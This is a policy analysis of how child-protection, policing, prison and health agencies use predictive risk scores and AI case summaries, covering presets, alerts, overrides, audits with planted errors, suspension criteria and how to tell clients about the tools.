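Allegheny's software presets an investigation for the highest scores and a closure for lower ones, but it applies no preset to some families because of their children's ages. For example, it presets nothing for a family that scores 19 and whose only child is 16, or for a family that scores 3 and has a toddler. The exception for young children makes sense because few people outside a family see a toddler from day to day, so if the hotline wrongly closes a report, there may never be a second call.

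A screener who disagrees with a preset has to persuade a supervisor to reverse it. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Chouldechova and colleagues found in a 2018 study that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of the investigations that were then mandatory at scores of 18 and above. But some of the county's screeners told Kawakami and colleagues, in interviews for a 2022 study, that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of departing from it.

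A preset puts that extra work on whoever disagrees, and the consequences depend on which option is preset. If the software wrongly presets an investigation and nobody objects, an official visits a family that did not need it. The visit may frighten them, but the investigator can see the mistake and close the case. If the software wrongly presets a closure and nobody objects, the agency learns of the mistake only if someone reports the family again or the child turns up injured. An agency that wants presets should therefore make a closure easier to reverse than an investigation. Workers who fear blame for a missed case may then reverse closures too freely, so somebody has to track how often they do it and what the investigators find.

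### Judging before or after seeing the score

Suppose a worker would recognise 60 out of 100 children in danger unaided, and the tool would also flag 60 of the 100. If their misses are unrelated, the tool catches 60% of the 40 children the worker missed, and only 16 are missed by both. If the worker sees the score first and goes along with it, the worker adds nothing and 40 are missed. The true figure would fall between 16 and 40, because the worker and the tool rely on the same past records.

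The argument against judging first is that people tend to defend a view once they have stated it. The Douglas County teams, who judged first, hardly ever changed their minds.

A worker could instead record a quick rating, look at the score, and then decide. In the 2018 study, Allegheny's screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of the threat to the child. Their decisions followed the product of the two ratings, a figure between 1 and 9, more closely than they followed the tool. This is to be expected, since the same people supplied the ratings and the decisions. But a rating entered before running the tool records what the screener thought before seeing the score. The county's procedure already has screeners complete the information on risk and safety first.

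Research from Vanderbilt's silent run, when clinicians could not see the model's scores, supports keeping the model's and the clinician's judgements separate and then using both. Walsh and colleagues cite the results as evidence that a model and face-to-face screening together predict suicide risk better than either does alone.

### A number, a band or reasons

A score from 1 to 20 is easy to misread. In the Colorado trial, a 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care, but it looks like a much higher risk. An agency could avoid this by showing the percentage and naming the event it refers to.

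Bands are quicker to read than scores and may stop people from arguing over small differences. But they put some families with almost the same risk in different bands, and some with very different risk in the same band. A screener who sees Allegheny's high-risk label, for example, cannot tell whether the score is 18 or 20.

Screeners find it harder to judge the reasons for a score. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. An agency could build that experiment into the tool, so that a screener can see what the score would be without, say, two reports that investigators had dismissed. The screener would then need a warning that a factor can raise the score without adding to the danger. For example, a mother's visits to a mental health clinic might raise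 the score even if they keep the household steady.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has considered showing several scores for different outcomes. The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

### An alert that interrupts

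Vanderbilt's trial compared two ways of showing the same warning. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model scored every patient who checked in at the participating neurology clinics and flagged those with an estimated 2% or higher chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. Software randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of the two displays. In the first, a window popped up in front of the clinician. In the second, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to see more.

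| | Pop-up window | Side panel | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or similar visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen for suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not applicable |
| Screening recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Walsh and colleagues describe the first result as an 18-fold higher rate, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The rate was about 11 times higher. Clinicians mostly ignored the side panel. They may have screened more patients than the table shows, because the count of recorded screenings seems to include only visits in which the clinician had first clicked to screen.

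Clinicians who saw the pop-up could decide whether to screen, and in 58% of visits they did not choose to. Of those who did, only about half recorded any screening, compared with 11 of 12 in the side-panel group. Some may have clicked just to close the window.

Interruptions also become less effective when there are too many of them. Walsh and colleagues name alert fatigue as the main drawback of pop-ups, but their trial was very unlikely to cause it, because the 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. A hotline screener who runs a tool on every call would see that many in a morning.

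The trial measured conversations and was too small to show whether they prevented suicide attempts. The average predicted risk among the 561 patients was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts within 30 days, but the hospital recorded none. Screening cannot explain the difference, because the model predicted about 10 attempts in the side-panel group, where hardly anyone was screened. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records missed attempts. The results of a silent run across a whole hospital can hide such an error, so an agency should also check the results in the unit where it plans to switch the tool on.

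An interruption suits a rare warning that calls for a small step, such as asking a patient a few questions. Information that a worker should weigh in every case is better shown in a fixed place on the screen, with a rule that the worker must open it.

### Second opinions, overrides and written reasons

In the Colorado counties, a team discussed every report. If five people spend 12 minutes on each, each report takes an hour of staff time. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, so doing the same there would take ten people working full time. A large office will have to save group discussion for the cases that need it.

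A case most clearly needs a second person when the worker's first rating conflicts with the score. If that happened in 20 of 80 reports a day, and a colleague spent 12 minutes on each, the reviews would take four hours a day. The colleague should review the case whether the worker is leaning towards the score or towards their own first rating. Requiring approval only for overrides would make it easier for workers to agree with the tool than to challenge it. A worker who drops a well-founded worry because the score is low can do as much damage as one who dismisses a high score.

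Letting workers override the tool freely makes sense where they have information it lacks, as the Colorado teams did. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes more sense where a worker has the same facts as the tool but weighs them differently. Few agencies can sort their cases this way in advance, but a supervisor can ask the worker which fact the score leaves out and approve the override quickly if there is a good answer.

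Workers should also have to give written reasons both when they follow the tool and when they override it. If only an override requires an explanation, a busy worker saves time by following the tool. Writing one sentence for every decision, naming the evidence, other than the score, that settled it, would take an office like Allegheny's perhaps 80 minutes a day. Making the sentence optional would not be enough. Clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial could type comments into the alert but did so in only 40 of 596 visits, and most of those comments only recorded whether the clinician had screened the patient and found nothing.

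### Summaries need their own rules

Workers can compare a score with the file and disagree with it, but the rules above do not help much when they read only a summary, because they have nothing to check the summary against.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a UK government body, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers must refer certain workers they believe to be dangerous, and the person they refer is the client. In October 2026, DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. British public bodies use these records to describe their algorithms. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

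The tool works at triage, the first look at a case. One model searches the evidence documents, another captions the images, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B writes a summary that cites a source for each point. Caseworkers find the summary attached to the case when they first open it. DBS states in the record that caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". DBS (2025) also promises in its privacy notice not to use people's data for automated decisions or profiling.

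DBS expects a referral to include documents such as minutes of disciplinary hearings, witness statements and records of any safeguarding investigation. Suppose a care home refers an assistant for shouting at a resident, and on the last page of one witness statement a colleague recalls seeing her slap another resident. If the search misses that page, the writing model never receives it. DBS runs automatic checks that compare the summary with the retrieved passages, and this summary would pass because everything in it is true. Its citations would also lead to the right pages, but the caseworker would read only about the shouting, not the reported slap.

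For this reason, Illingworth worries most about cases that stop at triage, and the DBS procedure supports his concern. If DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the evidence and allows eight weeks for a reply, which gives them a chance to correct a summary that is too harsh. But DBS sends no such letter when a caseworker closes a case that should have gone further.

DBS lists over-reliance as one of the tool's risks. DBS's remedies are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. But the workload is less alarming than he suggests. About 16 caseworkers handle about 1,200 cases a month, which leaves each roughly two hours per case if they do nothing else. That is enough to read many files in full. It will stop being enough if DBS uses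 the time saved to give each caseworker more cases, and DBS reports in its 2025-26 business plan that referrals have been increasing.

The testing is weaker. DBS tried the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has not published how often the summaries were wrong. Even if testers had found no serious omissions in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still be about 2%. At 1,200 cases a month, that would mean about 25 cases a month with something important missing.

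Results from another British summary tool are discouraging. The Home Office, the interior ministry, has used a language model to summarise asylum interviews since April 2026. Illingworth reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that officials checked 203 of the summaries and 45 (22%) failed. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, adds in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that error rates were higher in use than in the pilot, and that the Home Office's experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. The group campaigns against such uses of AI, but the counts come from the Home Office. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer one would probably leave out less, but the official reading the summary still could not tell what was missing.

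An agency that wants summaries anyway can make omissions easier to find. The software could list every document in the file with the number of times the summary cites it, and the worker would have to open any document with no citations. In the care home example, this would catch the omission only if the summary cited no other page of the same statement. A stricter rule would let workers use a summary to navigate a file but require them to read the evidence in full before closing a case. This would save less time, but it would protect decisions to close a case, which no client will challenge.

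### A division of tasks for a hotline

The division below follows Allegheny County in withholding the score from investigators. It uses no presets and brings in a second person when the screener's rating and the score disagree. Some evidence supports each part, but the combination is untested.

| Decision | What the tool does | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a child in danger now? | Stays silent | Call screener and supervisor | Send help without waiting for a score |
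| Does the law require an investigation? | Stays silent | Supervisor | A low score cannot close the report |
| Which report comes first? | Sorts the queue | Supervisor | Every report has a maximum waiting time |
| Do these records belong to this family? | Suggests matches | Call screener | Confirm each match before running the model |
| How worrying is the allegation? | Stays silent | Call screener | Record a rating before seeing the score |
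| Does the case need a second opinion? | Flags a conflict between rating and score | A second screener reviews it | Review it whichever way the first screener leans |
| Investigate, offer help or close? | Shows the risk as a percentage | Supervisor | Write one sentence of reasons, whether following or departing from the score |
| What does the file contain? | Drafts a summary with a list of uncited documents | Call screener | Read the evidence in full before recommending closure |
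| Did abuse or neglect happen? | Stays silent | Investigator | The investigator never sees the score |
| Should the agency open a case? | Stays silent | Caseworker and supervisor | Rely on what people found in the home |
| Should the child leave home? | Stays silent | Judge | Keep the score out of the court file |
| Should the tool keep running? | Reports its own faults and downtime | Named manager | Any worker can ask for a halt |

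## Checking that workers really decide

An agency that lets workers override a tool may still not know whether they use that power well. The easiest check is the override rate, which is how often workers override the tool, because the software usually logs this already.

Suppose two offices each override 5 of every 100 recommendations. In the first, the tool gets 95 cases right and the workers correct all 5 of its mistakes. In the second, the tool gets only 75 right, and the workers correct 2 mistakes but replace 3 correct recommendations with wrong ones. The first office makes 100 right decisions and the second makes 74, although both have an override rate of 5%.

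Neither a high nor a low rate of overrides proves that workers really decide. US federal probation officers may override the risk level their tool assigns. Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that these overrides did not improve prediction.

### VioGén

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the police give her.

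Critics often cite a finding that police leave the risk level unchanged 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also credits a 2014 study, and Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, cites Eticas. All three probably rely on the same count, made years before the police adopted the 2019 version of the form. Officials later gave a similar figure for The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but this was still before the major overhaul that the government announced in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

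The rate also leaves out some disagreement. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that officers can raise a risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high counts as agreeing with it. Officers also influence the level before the software computes it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form requires judgement, such as whether a man is excessively jealous. An officer who senses danger may answer yes to such an item and get a higher level without overriding the software.

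Some evidence suggests that officers were right to leave most risk levels unchanged. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study that followed 407 cases for three months. Of these, 211 had a VioGén rating of no appreciable risk, and only 3 of the women in those cases reported new violence. An officer who raised the level in a random 5% of the 211 cases would probably have missed all three.

According to Interior Ministry figures in The New York Times, 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. The newspaper also found that of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review, 55 had been rated at one of those two levels. Some of their officers may have known facts that should have raised the level, but the override rate doesn't show how many. Such killings are also extremely hard to predict. The newspaper counts at least 247 since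 2007 among women whom VioGén had assessed, and the system had handled about 700,000 cases by July 2022.

Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are letting the system decide. That may be true, but the figure alone can't establish it. Eticas also writes that "95% of police officers" leave the score unchanged, which is different from 95% of scores being left unchanged, because a few officers could be making most of the changes.

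### RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on leave, transfers and parole. Psychologists, social workers and other staff assess each prisoner every six months and enter either 10 or 43 risk factors. The software rates the risk of five events, including violent reoffending and breaking the terms of leave. About 100 "validators" confirm or change the ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against a rating, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the actual decision. Prisoners therefore depend on staff to make that decision themselves.

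Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matches that of the RisCanvi algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". According to a count by the newspaper La Vanguardia, quoted in the Spanish magazine Telos, staff contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses.

Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Its accuracy gives staff a reason to accept its ratings, but its leniency makes it harder to explain why they change so few. Staff who are stricter than the tool should want to raise a fair number of ratings. Perhaps they change their minds when they see the tool's rating.

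An audit published in 2024 shows how little 3.2% could correct. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) compared RisCanvi's ratings with what prisoners did after release. About 6.8% reoffended violently. The full version had given a high rating to 28% of these people and to 10% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000, that means 68 violent reoffenders, of whom the tool rates 19 as high risk and misses 49, along with 93 false alarms. If staff changed 32 of the 1,000 ratings, and every change correctly raised one of the 49, they would still miss 17. (Martínez Cristóbal describes such misses as people the tool judged to pose no risk, but Dribia also counted medium ratings as misses.)

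This doesn't show that staff could have recognised the people the tool missed. Staff can also accept a rating without letting it settle the decision. Camps points out that a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals likewise did not foresee using a fully automated system, but saw value in an algorithm for double-checking difficult cases. A better test of staff independence, which neither published rate measures, would be how often staff recommend leave for prisoners with high ratings and refuse it to prisoners with low ones.

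An override rate also leaves out people who have no rating. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

### An audit of 400 cases

An agency learns much more if workers record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. Take an invented audit of 400 cases. In each, a worker records whether to investigate, sees the tool's yes-or-no recommendation, and then makes the final decision. The worker's first judgement matches the recommendation in 300 cases and differs in 100. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each of those 100. Suppose the auditors can establish which:

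| | Tool was right | Worker's first judgement was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker switched to the tool's answer | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Worker held to the first judgement | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The workers end up right in 35 + 28 = 63 of the 100 cases. They would have been right in 53 if they had never switched and in 47 if they had always switched. The ordinary log would record only that they overrode the tool in 40 of 400 cases, or 10%.

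The workers switched to the tool's answer in 74% of the cases where it was right (35 of 47) and 47% of the cases where it was wrong (25 of 53). Workers who deferred without thinking would have switched about equally often in both, so these workers could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they also gave up 25 correct judgements, and automation bias would show up in an audit as switches like these.

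In the audit, when workers kept to their own judgement, they were right 28 times and wrong 12 times, a split that chance would seldom produce (p ≈ 0.02). This is good evidence that they improve on the tool. When they switched to the tool's judgement, they gained 35 right answers and lost 25, which could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.25), so the agency has only weak evidence that the tool improves on the workers. At the same rates, it would need a little over 900 cases for that gain to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

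The worker and the tool may both have been wrong in some of the 300 cases where they agreed, and the table would not show it. If both were wrong in 15 of these cases, 87% of all 400 final decisions would be right, compared with 68% if both were wrong in 90. Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the agreed cases.

Workers may also put little effort into a first judgement when they know they will see the tool's recommendation afterwards. The agency can discourage this by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, so that the first judgement stands.

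### Planting wrong scores

An agency can test whether workers notice when the tool fails by showing them scores it knows to be wrong. It should use closed cases in a practice session, so that no family suffers if a worker misses the error. It should tell workers that some scores are wrong, but not which ones.

Suppose the agency plants 40 wrong scores and workers catch 28, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the agency could not yet tell whether workers meet a required catch rate of 80%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 320 planted scores.

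The average may also hide a serious weakness. Workers may have caught 19 of the 20 blatant errors, such as a score of 19 for a family with almost no history, but only 9 of the 20 subtle ones, such as a score that counted one report twice. The agency should plant scores that are too low as well as too high, because workers may be quicker to question one kind than the other.

The test also needs correct scores, because workers who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Say the session includes 160 correct scores and workers reject 16 of them, or 10%. With a tool that is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, these workers would improve the results, because they would correct about 14 errors and wrongly reject 8 correct scores. They would not improve the results of a tool that is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100.

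An agency that uses AI summaries can test whether workers check them by deliberately leaving something out. For example, it could delete the sentence about a reported slap from a summary and see whether the caseworker finds the slap in the file. Workers will probably be more alert in any such test than on a busy afternoon, so the results are likely to overstate how carefully they usually check.

### When nobody learns the outcome

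The audit and the planted scores both need a right answer to compare against, and often there isn't one. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a model of reoffending predicts something that has not happened yet and may never happen, whatever officials decide.

The decision can also prevent anyone from learning whether the risk assessment was right, for example when a hotline closes a report and no investigator visits. In Catalonia, only prisoners whom staff allow out can break the terms of their leave, which helps explain why Dribia Data Research found such breaches after 0.58% of assessments. If police guard a woman whom VioGén rates at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high, or the guarding may have worked. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a Spanish book on VioGén, makes this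 point about police risk tools in general.

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports, investigates 400 and finds harm in 100 of them. If 10 of the 600 closed reports also involved harm, the hotline found 91% of the harmed children. If 100 did, it found half. The agency can't determine which is true from the investigators' records.

Blind second review is a partial check. The agency picks closed reports at random and gives an experienced colleague the information the first worker had, without the score, the first decision or anything that happened later. If the agency closed 600 reports and the colleague would have investigated 9 of the 60 sampled, the estimate for all 600 is 90, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 160. The agency can also reconsider those nine reports straight away, while a visit may still help.

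The reviewer's opinion is not proof of harm, and colleagues who trained in the same office may miss the same things. Having two people review some of the same reports shows how much careful workers disagree. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in Colorado, offer a more independent check. For RisCanvi, Dribia recommends recording outcomes systematically and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

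### Warning signs and when to suspend the tool

An agency can find some problems in its own records long before it knows the outcomes of its cases. At two minutes a page, a 40-page file takes 80 minutes to read, so a worker who confirms the recommendation after five minutes has not read the whole file. The worker may not need to read all of it, however, if the law requires the agency to investigate the case.

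Martínez Cristóbal describes Spanish officials who repeatedly approve reports without comment, and he attributes this to fear as well as workload. An official who contradicts the tool and is wrong takes the blame alone, whereas one who follows it can point to the protocol. Citing Eticas, he also reports that VioGén requires officers to write an additional report when they disagree with it. He bases his argument on documents and theory rather than on observing officials at work, but an agency can check its own disciplinary files for the pattern of blame he describes.

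| Warning sign | What to check | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers decide faster than they could read the file | Whether the case needed a full reading | Have someone else redo the rushed decisions, and cut caseloads |
| The same reasons appear in case after case | Whether a template supplies the wording | Remove the template and ask for a fact specific to the case |
| Workers face penalties or extra forms only when they override | How managers treat workers who followed a wrong score | End the penalty and apply one standard to both |
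| Overrides almost stop in one team or after caseloads rise | A blind review of that team's cases | If the review finds missed errors, hide the score until workers record a judgement |
| Many cases have no valid score | Whether workers treat a missing score as low risk | Clear the overdue assessments and correct that assumption |
| Workers miss too many planted errors | Which kinds they miss | Add a second reviewer, retrain and retest; suspend the tool if they fail again |
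| Switching to the tool's answer does more harm than good | Whether a larger audit agrees, and for which groups of clients | Suspend the tool for that decision while checking |
| A fault produces wrong scores | When the fault began | Suspend the tool at once and reopen the affected cases |

The agency should set these limits before it starts using the tool, because managers who have paid for it will be reluctant to switch it off. The agency also has to decide how much proof to demand. If workers must catch 80% of planted errors and they catch 20 of 40, the whole confidence interval (35% to 65%) is below the standard, and the agency should suspend the tool. If they catch 28, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes 80%. For irreversible decisions, the agency could reasonably require the whole interval to be above 80%, which would mean catching at least 37 of 40.

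Sargeant and colleagues warn that withholding only the model's most uncertain scores, which may seem a milder remedy, could put particular groups through a different process from everyone else if those scores are concentrated among them. They consider a visible warning beside the score safer under UK discrimination law, but leave open whether it improves decisions.

Suspending the tool won't help workers who have five minutes per file, since they will rush without it too. Suspension also requires a working procedure for deciding without a score, which staff should practise beforehand. Where protection depends on the score, as it does with VioGén, the agency must keep existing protection in place while the software is off. It should turn the tool back on only after workers have retaken the failed test with new cases and passed.

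## Telling clients that AI is used

An agency can truthfully tell clients that its workers make the decisions if it has checked that they really do. To tell clients anything about its use of AI, it first has to know which tools it runs, and California's state government failed badly at this.

### California's missing systems

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to report each year on "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have serious effects on people, such as those in criminal justice, health care or education. For the first report, the department sent 204 agencies a form that included the legal definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 replied and none reported such a system.

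The corrections department was one of the 198. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) points out that the department had been using COMPAS to score prisoners for at least a decade. The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use, three of them in corrections. One of the three is the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, gender and criminal history to rate from 1 to 5 how likely someone is to be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People rated 5 cannot join the state's community reentry programmes, and parole agents supervise them as "High Control". Anyone relying on the first report would have concluded that no such score existed.

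The technology department credits the change to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies. But the interviews it describes were with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of those agencies then withdrew their entries. About 165 of the 175 agencies that answered reported nothing. They could add a system late if they thought of one, but interviewing the agencies that answered "yes" is a poor way to catch a wrong answer of "none", which was the mistake in the first year.

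The law covers only state bodies, but counties run child protection in California. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that Los Angeles County decided in 2024 to keep a child protection risk tool it had been piloting. The state's list doesn't have to include that tool. The law's definition also requires a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, so a tool that summarises case files may not count.

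An agency making its own list should ask about decisions rather than AI. A manager asked "Does your team use high-risk AI?" may well say no, but she will probably think of several places if asked where in a case a worker sees a number, ranking, warning or text produced by software. The agency should then check the answers against its contracts and the settings of software it already owns, since vendors add AI features to existing products. The California Science Center, a museum, took its camera system off the state's list after confirming that staff had the automated features switched off.

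For each tool, the list should give the decision it affects, the people affected, the data it uses, who sees the output, the latest error rate and an employee who can answer questions. California's entries contain much of this, but no error rates. They also describe how people can contest a result. If a notice only promised a right of appeal, people would go to the wrong office, because the corrections department cannot change an automated Static Risk score. Someone who disputes the score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

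### What New York City tells families

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used a predictive model since 2018. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's public register of such tools, describes how it works. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates how likely ACS is to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of a child in the family within the next 24 months. A quality assurance unit reviews the investigations with the highest estimates, about 3,000 of 50,000 a year. ACS states in the register that the model affects only which cases are reviewed, and that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the estimates.

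The review can still change what happens to a family. A senior specialist may direct investigators to take steps they would otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra review affects case outcomes.

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Several lawyers and parents first heard of the model from The Markup's reporter, seven years after ACS began using it. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said nothing in the files her office receives suggests ACS uses such tools. Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother whom ACS began watching when she was three months pregnant, will probably never learn whether the model flagged her. Robin Frank, a lawyer for parents in Pittsburgh, worries that she is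 fighting an algorithm she can't see, according to the Associated Press.

The families have good reason to want to know. Severe harm is rare, and ACS's internal audit concluded that the model's predictions about the cases it flags "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". Most flagged families therefore get a second review because of a prediction that won't come true.

ACS tells critics that its tools only help staff decide which cases to look at first, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). That is a fair answer to the charge that software decides what happens to families, but it doesn't explain why ACS shouldn't tell families about the model. A better argument for not telling them is that a flagged family, or its lawyer, would soon mention the flag to the investigator, and ACS would lose the benefit of keeping scores from investigators.

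This argument only counts against telling a family its own result while the investigation is open. ACS could tell all 50,000 families that the model runs on every case and, after a case has closed, tell a family on request whether it was among the 3,000. Investigators would learn nothing from the general notice. The notice would also be easy to add because, as ACS has explained, state law already requires it to tell the people named in a report, in writing, that the report exists. The New York City Council (2025) has also voted to require ACS to give families information on legal services. Two more sentences would be enough: "Ten days into every investigation, a computer program uses our records to estimate the chance of physical or sexual abuse in the next two years. A senior team takes a second look at the cases with the highest estimates."

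### Registers, notice and consent

New York's register is useful to journalists, researchers and lawyers, but it is a poor way to inform clients. The 2026 edition covers 86 tools at 19 agencies. A mother under investigation would have to know the register exists, find the right entry among the 86 and guess whether the model had flagged her. Alex Foard, a city official, told the city council in October 2024 that the register gives only an aggregate view, and that telling individuals depends on each agency's procedures (citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on mechanisms for informing the public about AI/ADS decisions* (2024)).

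Corrections in a register also reach the public slowly. ACS first trained the model on cases from 2013 and 2014, and reported in March 2026 that it had retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. In August, Defector still described the older data. A city bill, *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), would create an office to take questions and complaints about particular tools, but only people who already know about a tool can complain about it.

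Notice means telling clients that the agency uses AI in assessing risk, and clients don't have to respond. Consent is the client's permission, which the agency must have before it uses the tool. It is valid only if the client understood the request and could refuse without a penalty. Valid consent therefore requires notice, but an agency can give notice without asking for consent.

Forms often blur the difference between notice and consent. If a parent under investigation has to sign "I agree" beneath a description of the model, the agency is pretending to offer a choice. A counselling client who signs a general privacy form has not given the agency permission to run a suicide-risk model. An agency that only wants proof of notice can have the worker record the date and the version of the text instead of asking for a signature.

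*What Should Clinicians Disclose to Clients Before Incorporating AI Into Assessments* (Barsky, 2026) recommends telling clients about the use of AI even where the law does not require consent, as with some court-mandated clients. Barsky, a social work professor and former chair of the National Association of Social Workers' ethics committee, says the clinician should explain what the AI is doing, why, and what recourse the client has.

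### What the notice should contain

Allegheny County wrote a script for the staff who phone parents to offer them Hello Baby. The county's *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* is friendly and plainly written. It makes clear that the services are voluntary and explains how parents can see their own service records, but it explains the model less well.

If a parent asks why the county selected her, the county's caller says that certain staff look at information about services she has used to see if Hello Baby "might be right for you". The caller mentions a "predictive risk model" only if she then asks how she got on the list. The model predicts court-ordered removal, but the caller describes the prediction as "future involvement with the County's child welfare system", which could mean anything from a phone call to removal. The softer wording may spare a new mother a shock,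 but it also keeps her from understanding what the county has estimated about her.

The script's answer about privacy is also too reassuring. According to the script, only the person who runs the model sees the results. But the county puts families on the caller's list because of those results, so the caller knows roughly how the parent scored. The script also doesn't mention that parents can opt out of the scoring, and the model has already run before the call.

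The table sets the script beside New York's register entry, using the eight things a client needs to know.

| What the client needs to know | Allegheny's script for parents | New York's public register |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Picks families for an offer of help | Picks investigations for a second review |
| Which data it uses | Birth records and county service records, without naming the services | The agency's records of investigations and foster care |
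| What it predicts | "Future involvement" with child welfare | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months |
| How often it errs | Missing | Missing |
| Who sees the result | Only the person who runs the model | Investigators and reviewers do not see scores |
| Who decides | The parent decides whether to accept help | Staff make the decisions about services |
| What the client may refuse | The services; it does not mention refusing the scoring | Missing |
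| What follows from refusing | Missing, beyond the assurance that services are voluntary | Missing |

Allegheny addresses parents directly but in vague terms, while New York describes its prediction more precisely in a document that hardly any family will read. Neither gives the error rate, which may be what a flagged client most needs to know.

The easiest way to give an error rate is as a count of people. For Hello Baby, a caller could explain that of every 100 families the model picks out, about 20 later have a child removed by the age of three and about 80 do not. The notice should also mention that the model misses people, so that clients don't take a low score as proof of safety. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors should admit this in the notice, which may also prompt managers to measure them.

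The description of the data has to be specific too. The Markup obtained documents showing that an earlier version of ACS's model used 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood. The register now describes the inputs as ACS's own records of past and current cases. A reader can't tell from that description whether the model still uses the neighbourhood.

Barsky wants clinicians to be just as specific about what the tool does, because software that corrects grammar differs greatly from software that writes a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Clients can't tell from "We use AI to support our work" which kind is meant. He also wants clinicians to base what they say about benefits and risks on research where they can. There may be no single error rate for a tool that summarises files, but clinicians can use the notice to warn clients that a summary may leave things out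 and to tell them whether a worker also reads the file.

### What clients want

Most of the research on clients' views concerns models that predict suicide attempts from health records. In a survey of 1,357 members of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, respondents supported such models in principle but worried that using them in clinics could compromise privacy and cause stigma, anxiety and strain between patient and clinician. They wanted only trusted clinicians to see the risk information. *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models* (Yarborough and Stumbo) draws on the survey and interviews to set out principles for health systems, including a patient's right to informed consent and a choice about whether to reveal or conceal their risk.

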